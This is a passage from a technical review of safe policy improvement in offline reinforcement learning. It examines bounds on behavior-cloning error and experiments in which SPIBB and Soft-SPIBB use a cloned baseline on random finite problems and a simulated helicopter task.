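*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound for this smoothed clone, with a separate table of counts for each time step. Its general theorem assumes that every candidate policy gives each action some minimum probability, that the set of candidates is not too complex, and that it contains a slightly randomized version of the expert. In finite problems, a suitable set of candidates meets these conditions for any expert. If the log has N ≥ |A| independent trajectories from one fixed policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

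$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi_b}\,\|\,P^{\hat\pi_b}\big) \le \frac{6|S||A|H\,\log(2e^4N)\,\log(12HN^2/\delta)}{N} + \frac{18|A|H}{N}$$

The dependence on N is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are very large. For 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 6,200. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the loss by 56R, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than R.

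Smoothing can also make a clone less safe. Suppose the baseline always takes the same action in some state, and the log has three visits to it. A clone based on raw frequencies matches the baseline exactly in that state. The smoothed clone takes the baseline's action with probability 4/7 and actions the baseline never takes with probability 3/7, and one of those might send the boat over the waterfall.

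### Maximum likelihood without smoothing

One can also keep the zeros and change the distance. The squared Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is

$$D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ never exceeds 2, so a missing action cannot make it infinite. The performance gap is at most $R \cdot D_H$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study a clone chosen by maximum likelihood from a finite set Π of policies that includes the baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ,

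$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi_b},P^{\pi_b}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The proof compares the likelihood of the log under a candidate policy, at squared distance D² from the baseline, with its likelihood under the baseline. The expected square root of the ratio of the candidate's likelihood to the baseline's is at most 1 − D²/2 for one trajectory and at most exp(−ND²/2) for N independent trajectories. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the candidate's likelihood reaches the baseline's is also at most exp(−ND²/2). Summing these probabilities over all candidates gives the bound.

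The clone's high likelihood shows that it is probably close to the baseline, because a distant policy rarely achieves such a high likelihood. Simão and colleagues treated the clone as the source of the data, which its high likelihood does not justify.

### Deterministic and stochastic baselines

If the baseline is deterministic, a single visit to a state reveals everything about its behavior there. The clone and the baseline then act identically until they reach a state that is missing from the log. Let $p_s$ be the probability that a trajectory visits state s. The log misses the state with probability $(1-p_s)^N$, so the chance that a fresh trajectory hits a missing state is, on average, at most

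$$\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^N \le \frac{|S|}{eN} \quad\text{(approximately)}$$

For 50 states and 1,000 trajectories, this is 0.018, so the expected loss is at most 0.018R. The bound is small because any state visited often enough to affect the loss much almost certainly appears in the log.

Foster and colleagues give a version that holds with high probability. For a deterministic baseline, the loss is at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. With 50 states and 4 actions there are $4^{50}$ deterministic policies, so the bound is 0.58R at δ = 0.05. Trajectory length does not appear in the bound. In their experiments with neural networks, the loss did not grow with length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

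In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove an expected loss of order |S|H²/N for rewards of up to 1 per step, and show that no method can do better in the worst case. This earlier result looks worse because it lets the expert follow a different rule at each time step, so the clone has to learn H separate tables. SPIBB's baseline has a single table, which removes one factor of H.

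A stochastic baseline is harder to copy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that even with one state, the distance between the clone's action probabilities and the expert's shrinks only like √(|A|/N). But they prove that the count-based clone's *expected* loss is still of order |S|H²/N, up to a logarithmic factor. They pair the clone's trajectories with the expert's and show that errors in visited states average out to zero, so only states missing from the log contribute to the expected loss.

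This average is the wrong quantity for safe policy improvement because it can be small even when some logs produce a clone worse than the behavior policy, as in the earlier one-state example. Markov's inequality cannot turn the average into a probability bound, because it requires a nonnegative quantity and the loss is negative whenever the clone outperforms the behavior policy.

Foster and colleagues show that the slower rate is unavoidable. For any learner, there is a problem with three states and two actions in which, with probability at least 1/8, the loss is at least a constant times √(σ²/N). Here

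$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\big(V_h^{\pi_b}(s_h)-Q_h^{\pi_b}(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big]$$

measures how much the return depends on the baseline's own random choices. It is zero for a deterministic baseline and never exceeds the variance of the return. The lower bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in new states. Their upper bound for log-loss cloning has the same form, with an extra factor of √log(|Π|/δ) and a smaller term of order 1/N.

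At least one later paper blurs the distinction. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that improves on a reference policy while limiting unsafe behavior, and they suggest cloning the behavior policy if no reference is available. They put the gap between the count-based clone and the behavior policy at order min{1, |S|/N}, citing Rajaraman and colleagues and Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*

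Rajaraman and colleagues prove the |S|/N rate for the expected probability that the clone chooses a different action from a deterministic expert. Kumar and colleagues bound expected performance, and their rate includes the horizon. Neither result supports |S|/N as the distance between the clone and a stochastic policy. With one state, two equally likely actions and 10,000 logged decisions, |S|/N is 0.0001, but the clone's probabilities are typically off by 0.005. Wei and colleagues' small test used a stochastic behavior policy, a mixture of an optimal and a random policy.

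### Why errors in rarely visited states cost little

SPIBB copies the clone in the states where the clone is least accurate. But the baseline seldom visits those states, so errors there have little effect on the clone's overall performance.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses an inequality that makes this weighting explicit. The difference in performance between two policies is at most a horizon factor times the distance between their action probabilities (the sum of absolute differences), averaged over the states that one of them visits. In a state with n visits, the expected distance is at most about √(|A|/n).

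Suppose 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps are spread evenly over 50 states, so that each state has 400 visits. With 4 actions, the distance in each state is about 0.1. A state with only 4 visits has a distance of about 1, ten times as large, but has a hundredth of the weight. It therefore contributes a tenth as much to the average as a state with 400 visits.

The KL chain shows how these contributions add up. For a smoothed clone with enough data, the expected divergence in a state is about (|A| − 1)/(2n), while the number of times a trajectory visits the state is about n/N. The product is (|A| − 1)/(2N), whatever n is. Every state adds the same amount, and by Pinsker's inequality the loss is at most about

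$$R\sqrt{\frac{|S|(|A|-1)}{4N}}$$

That is 0.19R in the example. Averaging distances state by state gives about R instead, because it introduces a factor of √H. Either way, the rate is of order √(|S||A|/N) up to horizon factors.

Even this overstates the typical loss, since it allows for all the errors shifting performance in the same direction, when they are random and largely cancel. By a first-order calculation, which is not a theorem from any of these papers, the standard deviation of the clone's performance is at most that of a single return divided by √N. For returns between 0 and 1 and 1,000 trajectories, it is at most 0.016. In the one-state example with 100 trajectories, it is 0.05, which is consistent with the 1.8% chance of falling below 0.4, two standard deviations under the baseline. The approximation is poor when many states have few visits.

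### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the split between deterministic and stochastic experts. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the known lower bounds on the number of trajectories needed for a loss of ε, which grow like 1/ε for deterministic experts and 1/ε² for stochastic ones. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds the same slow rate, H/√N, for stochastic experts when the learner rounds continuous actions to a grid.

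*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner who sees a noisy expert but wants to match the expert's underlying noise-free policy. The required number of trajectories grows like H/ε², even if the learner can query the noisy expert. In safe policy improvement, the learner must instead improve on the noisy policy that generated the data.

All the bounds for maximum likelihood above assume that the baseline is among the candidate policies. If it is not, log-loss cloning gets worse as trajectories grow longer, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The assumption can fail even for a table with an entry for every state and action, because such a table cannot represent a clinician who reacts to something the record omits.

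Cloning error can be much worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss of simple cloning methods can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

### A smaller term for the 2020 guarantee

Foster and colleagues' bound can replace the clone's term in Simão and colleagues' theorem. None of these papers makes that substitution, so what follows is an independent calculation. If SPIBB's policy loses at most ζ against the clone with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ − δ' it loses at most

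$$\zeta + R\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta')}{N}}$$

against the true baseline.

The formula applies only to a finite set of policies. Suppose the baseline's probabilities are all whole percentages, and the clone is the maximum-likelihood policy of that kind. With four actions, there are 176,851 possible distributions per state, so log |Π| is about 604 for 50 states. Allowing only multiples of 10% would still leave about half of that. If the probabilities can take any value, the argument is more technical and adds logarithmic factors.

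The table compares the bounds for returns between 0 and 1, with δ' = 0.05.

| Bound on the clone's loss | Baseline | At 1,000 trajectories | Trajectories for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simão and colleagues, γ = 0.95 | any | 22 | 49 million |
| KL bound with Pinsker's inequality, 20 steps | any | 56 | 1.6 billion |
| Hellinger bound | stochastic, whole percentages | 1.1 | 121,000 |
| Foster and colleagues | deterministic | 0.58 | 5,800 |

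The Hellinger bound needs about 400 times fewer trajectories than the 2020 term and avoids the doubtful second use of Simão and colleagues' lemma. But at N∧ = 7, SPIBB's own term of about 280 is still much larger than all the other terms.

The substitution does not fix the other doubtful step, which applies SPIBB's guarantee with the clone as the baseline. The guarantee does not carry over to the clone just because the clone is close to the true baseline. The Hellinger bound limits the difference between the two policies over one trajectory, but the differences compound over a whole log, and two policies as far apart as the bound allows would generate logs with practically no overlap.

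The argument about rare states does not help here either, because it weights errors by how often the baseline visits each state, not how often the new policy does. Suppose the baseline takes some opening action in 7 of 1,000 trajectories, and the action always leads to a state that nothing else reaches. With N∧ = 7 the action counts as well sampled, so SPIBB may take it every time. The next state then has about 140 times the weight it had under the baseline, but the log contains only seven visits to it. Unless the baseline took the same action on all seven visits, SPIBB copies the clone's probabilities for every action there. SPIBB's value estimates use those probabilities, but the probabilities come from the same seven visits. A valid proof would have to control the clone's error in the states the new policy visits, even though the clone, the estimated model and the new policy all depend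 on the same log.

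## Random finite problems with a counted baseline

Simão and colleagues also measured how SPIBB behaves when it has to copy a clone, because the proofs do not establish this and the 2020 theorem's added term is far larger than any possible loss, even on small problems. They ran the same algorithms on many small random problems, once with the true baseline and once with the count-based clone, so any difference in the results comes from the clone.

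### Problems, baselines and scores

Each problem has 50 states and 4 actions, and each action in each state can lead to at most four next states, chosen at random. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal state, which ends the trajectory. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

The goal is the state that is hardest to reach from the start. The released code that generates the problems, *garnets.py*, tries every state except the start as the goal and keeps the one with the lowest optimal value. It skips any goal whose optimal value is below 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.08, which rules out states that are practically unreachable.

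The baseline is random too, but its quality is fixed in advance. A parameter η places its performance between that of a uniformly random policy $\pi_u$ and that of the optimal policy π*:

$$\rho(\pi_b, M^*) = \eta\,\rho(\pi^*, M^*) + (1-\eta)\,\rho(\pi_u, M^*)$$

To build a baseline with η = 0.9, the code computes the optimal action values Q* and sets the action probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. It starts with a very large β, which gives a practically optimal policy, and lowers β by 10% at a time until performance has fallen halfway to the target. Then it picks a random state, cuts the best action's probability there by a tenth, rescales the others, and repeats this until performance reaches the target. The resulting baseline mostly gives better actions higher probabilities, with some arbitrary mistakes scattered over the states.

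Because every run has a different problem and a different baseline, Simão and colleagues normalize the results:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{\text{gain of } \pi \text{ over the baseline}}{\text{gain of the optimal policy over the baseline}}$$

Each gain is a difference in performance in the true environment, so the true baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. A negative score means the new policy is worse than the true baseline.

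The size of a negative score depends heavily on η. Suppose the optimal policy is worth 0.50 and the random one 0.10. With η = 0.9 the baseline is worth 0.46, so there is only 0.04 left to gain. A new policy worth 0.42 then scores −1, and the random policy scores −9. With η = 0.1 the baseline is worth 0.14, and the random policy scores only −0.11, even though it falls 0.04 below the baseline, the same loss that scored −1 at η = 0.9.

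The logs contain between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. Simão and colleagues used 250,000 random seeds for each setting. The released script for the experiment, *randomMDPs_unknownBehaviourPolicy_main.py*, computes each new policy's performance exactly from the true transition probabilities, so the scores contain no measurement noise.

The paper plots two numbers for each method, the mean score and the 1%-quantile. If the 1%-quantile is negative, more than 1% of the runs ended below the baseline. The quantile doesn't measure how bad the worst runs were. Earlier SPIBB papers reported the average of the worst 1% of runs, which does.

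### What each method may change

SPIBB used a count threshold of N∧ = 7, and Soft-SPIBB used ε = 0.5 in the faster of Nadjahi and colleagues' two versions. This version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty, until the budget runs out. In the released code, an action with n observations has an uncertainty of about 3.46/√n. The script also doubles ε, so the listed 0.5 gives a budget of 1. The algorithm can then move a probability of about 0.14 between two actions seen once each, 0.38 between two seen seven times each, and any amount once both have 48 observations.

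Two of the competing methods don't use the baseline, so they are the obvious alternatives for someone who doesn't have it. The first simply optimizes the estimated model. The second, the reward-adjusted Markov decision process (RaMDP), first subtracts a penalty of κ/√n from the reward of each action, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log. With κ = 0.003, the penalty for an action seen once is 0.003 each time the policy takes it. The script treats an action that never appears in the log as if it had 0.00001 observations, which makes its penalty about 0.95, almost as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

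RaMDP is sensitive to κ. Nadjahi and colleagues found that at κ = 0.0035 and above, its policies became so cautious that they no longer headed for the goal. RaMDP is meant to include a safety test, but Laroche and colleagues report that the test always failed in their experiments, so they plotted the untested policies. The 2020 script also omits the test. The published curves therefore show the effect of the penalty alone.

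### Results with a strong baseline

The main results are for η = 0.9, where the baseline is nearly optimal and hard to improve. They are reported only as curves, so only the broad pattern can be read from them reliably.

On small logs, the clone by itself performs slightly worse than the true baseline on average, but the gap closes quickly as the log grows. Its 1%-quantile is much lower when there are few trajectories. The small loss in the mean probably comes at least partly from states that don't appear in the log, where the clone acts at random and the baseline would have acted almost optimally.

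SPIBB had a slightly higher mean score with the clone than with the true baseline. So did Soft-SPIBB, a result that Simão and colleagues call surprising.

Using the clone instead of the true baseline hurts performance at the 1%-quantile. On the smallest logs, SPIBB with the clone does about as badly as the clone itself, because few state-action pairs have seven observations and SPIBB mostly returns the policy it was given. At around 100 trajectories, its 1%-quantile is close to that of SPIBB with the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB follows the same pattern.

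For comparison, Nadjahi and colleagues gave Soft-SPIBB the true baseline in a similar benchmark. Even by a strict measure, the average of the worst 0.1% of runs, it was slightly unsafe only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories. The settings and measures differ, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but not knowing the baseline seems to matter mainly below about 100 trajectories on problems of this size.

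RaMDP and the plain method both reached fairly high means, but they often returned policies much worse than the clone. SPIBB with a clone would have been a better choice than either for someone who wanted a reliable improvement but didn't have the baseline. This is the experiment's strongest practical result, and it does not depend on the disputed proof.

Simão and colleagues don't report how often the new policy turned out worse than the true baseline on these problems. They could easily have computed this from the runs, and it is the number a user of the method would most want to know.

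### Results with a weak baseline

The paper leaves out the η = 0.1 results for lack of space and describes them as similar. Simão's 2023 thesis includes them, and they look rather different. All the methods, including RaMDP and the plain method, reliably improved on the baseline. The clone's 1%-quantile was slightly below the true baseline on small logs, and SPIBB with the clone behaved similarly.

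This is weak evidence about safety, because a baseline that is barely better than random is easy to beat. The clone also loses little performance by choosing at random in an unseen state when the old policy was nearly random. And because a weak baseline takes longer to reach the goal, each trajectory contains more decisions to learn from. The strong baseline is the relevant test for most applications, since people who worry about doing worse than the current policy usually have a decent one.

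### Why might a clone raise the average?

Simão and colleagues attribute the higher mean to the clone's random errors. In some states, the clone takes the best action more often than the baseline did, which improves the new policy. In other states it takes a bad action more often, but the algorithm can then choose a route that avoids those states, so the errors improve performance on average.

A small example shows how SPIBB could do better with a cloned baseline than with the true one. Two routes lead from the start to two different states, and the true baseline is worth 0.5 in each. The log has plenty of data on the choice of route but little on what to do afterwards, so SPIBB must copy the clone there. Suppose the clone is worth either 0.4 or 0.6 in each state, independently and with equal probability. Picking the better route then gives 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise, for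 an average of 0.55, compared with 0.5 under the true baseline.

The gain is real in this example because the new policy carries out the clone's choices. A lucky error in the estimated transitions gives no such gain, because that error does not exist in the true environment. But the argument requires the algorithm to recognize which states have the lucky errors, using the same few visits that produced them. How much of the possible gain survives has to be measured, and neither the paper nor the thesis tests the explanation separately.

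The paper overlooks at least one other explanation. SPIBB copies an action's probability from the baseline only if the action has a low count, and a low count also makes the clone's estimate of that probability low. Suppose a state has 40 visits and the baseline chooses one of its actions with probability 0.2. That action has fewer than seven observations in about 29% of logs. In those logs, the clone gives it an average probability of 0.126, while SPIBB with the true baseline would keep 0.2. The difference goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. This shift should usually help, because the baselines in this benchmark come from the optimal action values and so most rarely chosen actions are poor.

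Actions that never appear in the log are the extreme case. In *spibb.py*, which implements the algorithms, neither SPIBB nor Soft-SPIBB can move any probability away from such an action. If the true baseline takes the action 5% of the time, a new policy built from it does too. The clone gives the action probability zero in any state that the log visits, so a new policy built from the clone never takes it there.

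Using the true baseline also harms planning, because the estimated model in *modelTransitions.py* treats an action without data as ending the trajectory with no reward. The algorithm therefore undervalues every state in which the baseline sometimes takes such an action, and may avoid good routes. The clone avoids this problem in visited states.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by building a second clone from new actions drawn from the true baseline, with as many draws in each state as the log has visits. The second clone would have the same amount of random error as the original, but its errors would be unrelated to the counts that SPIBB uses. It should also raise the mean if the gain comes from steering toward lucky errors, but the gain should mostly vanish if it comes from the link between low counts and low probabilities. The benchmark generates its own baselines, so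 this would take only a few extra lines of code.

A gain from steering should appear wherever the new policy has a choice of routes, but a gain from dropping rare actions depends on those actions being bad, and would turn into a loss where the old policy rarely took the best action. A related effect appears in policy evaluation, which can be more accurate with estimated action probabilities than with the true ones.

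### How far the benchmark favors the clone

The baseline in these problems depends only on the recorded state, so a table of action frequencies can represent it exactly. The clone's only errors come from sampling and from choosing actions at random in states that don't appear in the data. More data removes both kinds of error, but it would not remove all the errors in a clone of a clinician who relies on unrecorded information.

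The problems also have only 50 states, so the clone has only 150 free probabilities to estimate, and 100 trajectories provide many observations for most of the states that matter. The 100-trajectory figure should not apply to a problem with thousands of states.

The random transitions probably also make errors less harmful. A bad action sends the learner to one of up to four random states, from which it can usually still reach the goal. The baseline also tends to visit most of the states eventually because of these transitions, so the new policy rarely reaches a state that is missing from the log. In a problem with narrow safe paths, a clone that acts at random in unfamiliar states could do far more damage.

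The script gives every method the true reward function, so each one has to estimate only the transitions from the log.

The settings for N∧, ε and κ come from earlier work by Nadjahi and colleagues, whose benchmark was nearly the same but had a second, easier goal. They could measure the true performance of thousands of policies, which someone tuning a method with a single log cannot do. This matters less for the comparison between methods, because RaMDP was tuned the same way and depended more on that tuning. Simão and colleagues also repeated the search with the clone and found no significant differences between settings.

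The baselines are stochastic, which makes them harder to clone than deterministic policies. At η = 0.9, they are also so good that even small cloning errors can make the new policy perform worse than the baseline.

Later replications on finite problems are hard to find. Wienhöft and colleagues and Engelen and colleagues both take the baseline as given, and Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB only with the clone. The finding that using a clone instead of the true baseline loses little performance beyond about 100 trajectories therefore rests on one benchmark, which had a very large number of runs but only one problem size.

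## A simulated helicopter with two cloned baselines

In a problem with 50 states, a log can contain many visits to each one, but when a state consists of exact positions and speeds, the same state almost never occurs twice. A clone made by counting would then repeat the one logged action in each logged state and act at random everywhere else. Simão and colleagues therefore tested two other kinds of clone on a simulated helicopter. They report that with the smaller logs, the new policy scored below the true baseline in a fifth to a half of the runs that used a clone.

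### The task and the baseline

Laroche and colleagues designed the task. A helicopter flies in a square with sides of length 1, and its state is two position coordinates and two velocities, with each velocity between −1 and 1. It starts at a random point in the lower-left ninth of the square with a random velocity. At each time step of 0.1, the policy chooses one of nine actions, which combine backward, zero or forward thrust in each of the two directions. Full thrust changes a velocity by 0.1 per step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 also changes the velocity, and separate noise changes the position.

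The only reward comes at the end of the flight. If either velocity leaves its range, the motor melts and the reward is −1. If the helicopter leaves the square at a distance d from the upper-right corner, the reward is 1/d − 4, limited to between −1 and 10. For example, a distance of 0.1 earns 6 and a distance of 0.2 earns 1. A policy's score is its average final reward.

Simão describes how the baseline was made. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is a neural network that estimates action values, trained in the simulator until shortly before it converged. A softmax then turned its estimates into probabilities:

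$$\pi_b(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

This baseline is stochastic and scores 2.27 on average.

Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 logs for each method at each of two sizes, 3,000 and 10,000 transitions (single time steps). At top speed the helicopter crosses the square in ten steps, so the smaller logs probably contain a few hundred flights. Using this many logs improves on earlier helicopter experiments, which trained 15 policies on each of 20 logs. In *SPIBB-DQN*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that plain DQN averaged 1.7 on one log of 10,000 transitions but −0.5 across 20 such logs.

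### A clone from nearby states and a clone from a classifier

The first clone replaces counts with pseudo-counts, which give partial credit for similar states. The pseudo-count of action a in state s is

$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{j:\,a_j=a}\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\|s-s_j\|_2}{d_0}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the logged transitions with that action, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. With $d_0$ = 0.2, the value in Nadjahi and colleagues' helicopter experiments, a logged state 0.05 away adds 0.75 to the pseudo-count and one 0.2 away adds nothing. Writing Ñ(s) for the sum over all actions, the count clone is

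$$\hat\pi_c(a|s) = \begin{cases}\tilde N(s,a)/\tilde N(s) & \text{if } \tilde N(s)>0\\ 1/|A| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This clone averages the baseline's actions across a neighborhood. If the baseline brakes at one speed and accelerates at a slightly lower one, the clone sometimes brakes and sometimes accelerates at both speeds. More data does not remove this error unless $d_0$ shrinks too. The count clone's average score was 1.22 with 3,000 transitions and only 1.26 with 10,000.

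The second clone is a neural network that predicts the logged action from the state. Training minimizes the average negative log-likelihood,

$$L = -\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\hat\pi_n(a_j|s_j)$$

The network has four inputs, hidden layers of 32, 128 and 28 units, and nine outputs, for a total of about 8,300 weights. Training on 80% of the smaller log provides only 2,400 examples, so overfitting is a serious risk. Simão and colleagues measured the loss on the other 20% after every pass through the training data and kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss.

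The neural clone's average rose from 1.47 to 1.88 with the larger logs, but its results varied much more from log to log than the count clone's. The task also favors the neural clone, which can represent the baseline nearly exactly because the baseline is itself a softmax over a network of almost the same shape. It would not have this advantage if the baseline were a human pilot.

### How the clone enters the training

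SPIBB cannot compute exact action values here, so it trains a network to estimate them. For each logged transition with reward r and next state s′, SPIBB-DQN moves the network's estimate toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\,\text{rare}}\hat\pi_b(a'|s')\,Q(s',a') + \Big(\sum_{a'\,\text{frequent}}\hat\pi_b(a'|s')\Big)\max_{a'\,\text{frequent}}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

An action is rare if its pseudo-count is below N∧. The clone's probabilities affect every value estimate as well as the final policy. Soft-SPIBB uses the same pseudo-counts to measure the uncertainty about an action as 1/√Ñ(s, a).

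The two competing methods need no baseline. Double-DQN is a standard variant of DQN with no protection against sparse data. RaMDP, the penalty method from the finite experiment, here subtracts κ/√Ñ from each logged reward.

### Failure rates

Simão and colleagues report the share of policies that scored above the true baseline's average. The table gives the remaining share as the failure rate.

| Method | Baseline supplied | Fails, 3,000 | Mean | 1%-quantile | Fails, 10,000 | Mean | 1%-quantile |
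|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | true | 7.2% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 0.8% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB | neural clone | 41.8% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.7% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB | count clone | 48.6% | 2.23 | 1.21 | 7.0% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | true | 1.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 0.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB | neural clone | 24.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 0.4% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB | count clone | 21.5% | 2.66 | 1.51 | 2.0% | 3.45 | 2.09 |
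| Neural clone alone | – | 99.8% | 1.47 | 0.75 | 96.8% | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| Count clone alone | – | 100.0% | 1.22 | 1.05 | 100.0% | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| RaMDP | none | 99.4% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 12.4% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | none | 99.9% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 92.4% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

A policy counts as a failure here even if it scores only slightly below the baseline's average. Scores come from a limited number of test flights, so the true baseline itself scored below its own average in half of its tests, with a 1%-quantile of 2.18, and a perfect copy would also fail half the time. SPIBB with the count clone has about that failure rate at 3,000 transitions, but its 1%-quantile is 1.21, so some of its failures are far worse than test noise would explain. Soft-SPIBB did better, and with either clone, 90% of its policies from the smaller logs lost no more than about 0.16.

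According to the paper's abstract, a cloned baseline causes "little loss of performance" compared with the true one. This fairly describes Soft-SPIBB with 10,000 transitions. With the true baseline, Soft-SPIBB improved on the baseline's score of 2.27 by 1.27 points. It kept 81% of that gain with the neural clone and 93% with the count clone, while SPIBB kept only 65% of its gain with the neural clone and 45% with the count clone.

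The claim is wrong with 3,000 transitions. SPIBB's gain of 0.58 fell to 0.02 with the neural clone and became a loss of 0.04 with the count clone. Soft-SPIBB kept 29% and 54% of its gain with the two clones, but it failed more than 20 times as often as with the true baseline. None of the four pairings of algorithm and clone kept the chance of any loss within 5% at this size. With 10,000 transitions, all of them did except SPIBB with the count clone.

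Cloning slightly raised the average on the random finite problems but lowered it in all eight helicopter comparisons. This is probably because the finite clone's errors were mostly sampling noise, which sometimes helps, whereas both helicopter clones are almost always worse than the baseline.

Training with a cloned baseline still worked better than training without a baseline. At 3,000 transitions, RaMDP and Double-DQN almost never matched the baseline, and their worst policies crashed or missed the corner on nearly every flight. At 10,000, RaMDP had a higher mean than SPIBB with either clone, but it failed more often, and its 1%-quantile was only 0.23. Soft-SPIBB with either clone beat RaMDP on every measure at both dataset sizes.

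### Why the weaker clone gives the higher mean

The count clone performs worse than the neural clone both by itself and under SPIBB, but under Soft-SPIBB it gives the higher mean at both sizes. Simão and colleagues conclude that Soft-SPIBB is less sensitive than SPIBB to errors in the clone.

Suppose, for example, that in some state the best action has a pseudo-count of 4 and the other eight have 1 each. The count clone then gives the eight actions a total probability of 0.67. With N∧ = 3 they are all rare, so SPIBB must leave their probabilities unchanged. For Soft-SPIBB, the uncertainty is 0.5 for the best action and 1 for each of the others. Moving probability to the best action therefore uses 1.5 of the budget per unit, so a budget of 0.6 allows a shift of 0.4, which leaves 0.27 on the eight worse actions.

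This explains why Soft-SPIBB can repair a clone, but not why it does better with the count clone than with the neural one. A plausible reason, which the paper does not test, is that the count clone and the uncertainties come from the same pseudo-counts. Taking away an action's whole probability uses up

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde N(s,a)}}\cdot\frac{\tilde N(s,a)}{\tilde N(s)} = \frac{\sqrt{\tilde N(s,a)}}{\tilde N(s)}$$

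of the budget, plus the cost of adding that probability to another action. The rarer the action, the cheaper it is to remove.

The neural clone doesn't have this property. It might give a probability of 0.1 to an action with a pseudo-count of 0.01, and removing that action would require a budget of at least 1.0, more than the total available. As on the finite problems, the extreme case is an action with no data, which Soft-SPIBB cannot remove. The count clone avoids such actions wherever the log has data nearby.

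Later work supports this explanation indirectly. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended Soft-SPIBB to larger problems with a neural clone. They estimate only the uncertainty about the state, û(s), and divide it by the square root of the clone's probability:

$$\hat u(s,a) = \frac{\hat u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\pi_b(a|s)}}$$

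With exact counts, this gives the usual 1/√n formula up to a constant. It also guarantees that the uncertainties are consistent with the clone on which actions are rare. On the Atari game Seaquest, it clearly outperformed estimating uncertainty separately for each state and action. The test covered only this game and did not include a count clone.

Soft-SPIBB's extra freedom to depart from the count clone probably also explains why its worst runs were worse with that clone. At 10,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB failed in 2.0% of runs with the count clone and 0.4% with the neural clone, and the 1%-quantiles were 2.09 and 2.47. The neural clone is therefore safer at that size, despite its lower mean. At 3,000 transitions, the difference in failure rates, 21.5% against 24.0%, could be due to chance.

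### No guarantee for continuous states

The finite-state theorem for a cloned baseline does not apply here because its error term grows with the number of states, which is infinite. Dividing the state space into cells would not solve this. Ten intervals per coordinate give 10,000 cells, and with nine actions the error term would fall below the largest possible loss only after about 135,000 flights. The helicopter's position within a cell would also matter, so the cells would not be true states of a Markov decision process. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that even with a known baseline, Soft-SPIBB has no safety guarantee once a neural network estimates the values.

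Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, prove a bound for continuous states that needs no clone. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the log has at least N∧ examples of it within a radius r and its estimated value is at least the baseline's. In all other states it defers to whoever made the decisions before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

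$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N_\wedge}\log\frac{M}{\delta}} + 3\epsilon_r$$

Here M is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-sampled region, and $\epsilon_r$ is the most that action values can differ within a ball.

The bound avoids the clone's error because the real baseline still chooses the actions wherever data are scarce. That works for a doctor with a decision aid, but not for a controller that has to fly without the baseline. The bound is also loose. With the helicopter's maximum reward of 10, its training discount of 0.9, N∧ = 50, δ = 0.05 and 100 balls, the first term is about 28, although no policy can lose more than 11.

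### Settings chosen with the simulator

For the cloned versions with 10,000 transitions, Simão and colleagues tried four values of N∧ and four of Soft-SPIBB's budget ε, and chose N∧ = 3 and ε = 0.6. With 3,000 transitions, they tried four values of N∧ and seven of ε, and chose N∧ = 1 and ε = 0.8. These values match those used with the true baseline. This search, like the one for the finite problems, needed access to the true environment, so the failure rates in the table are for a well-tuned method.

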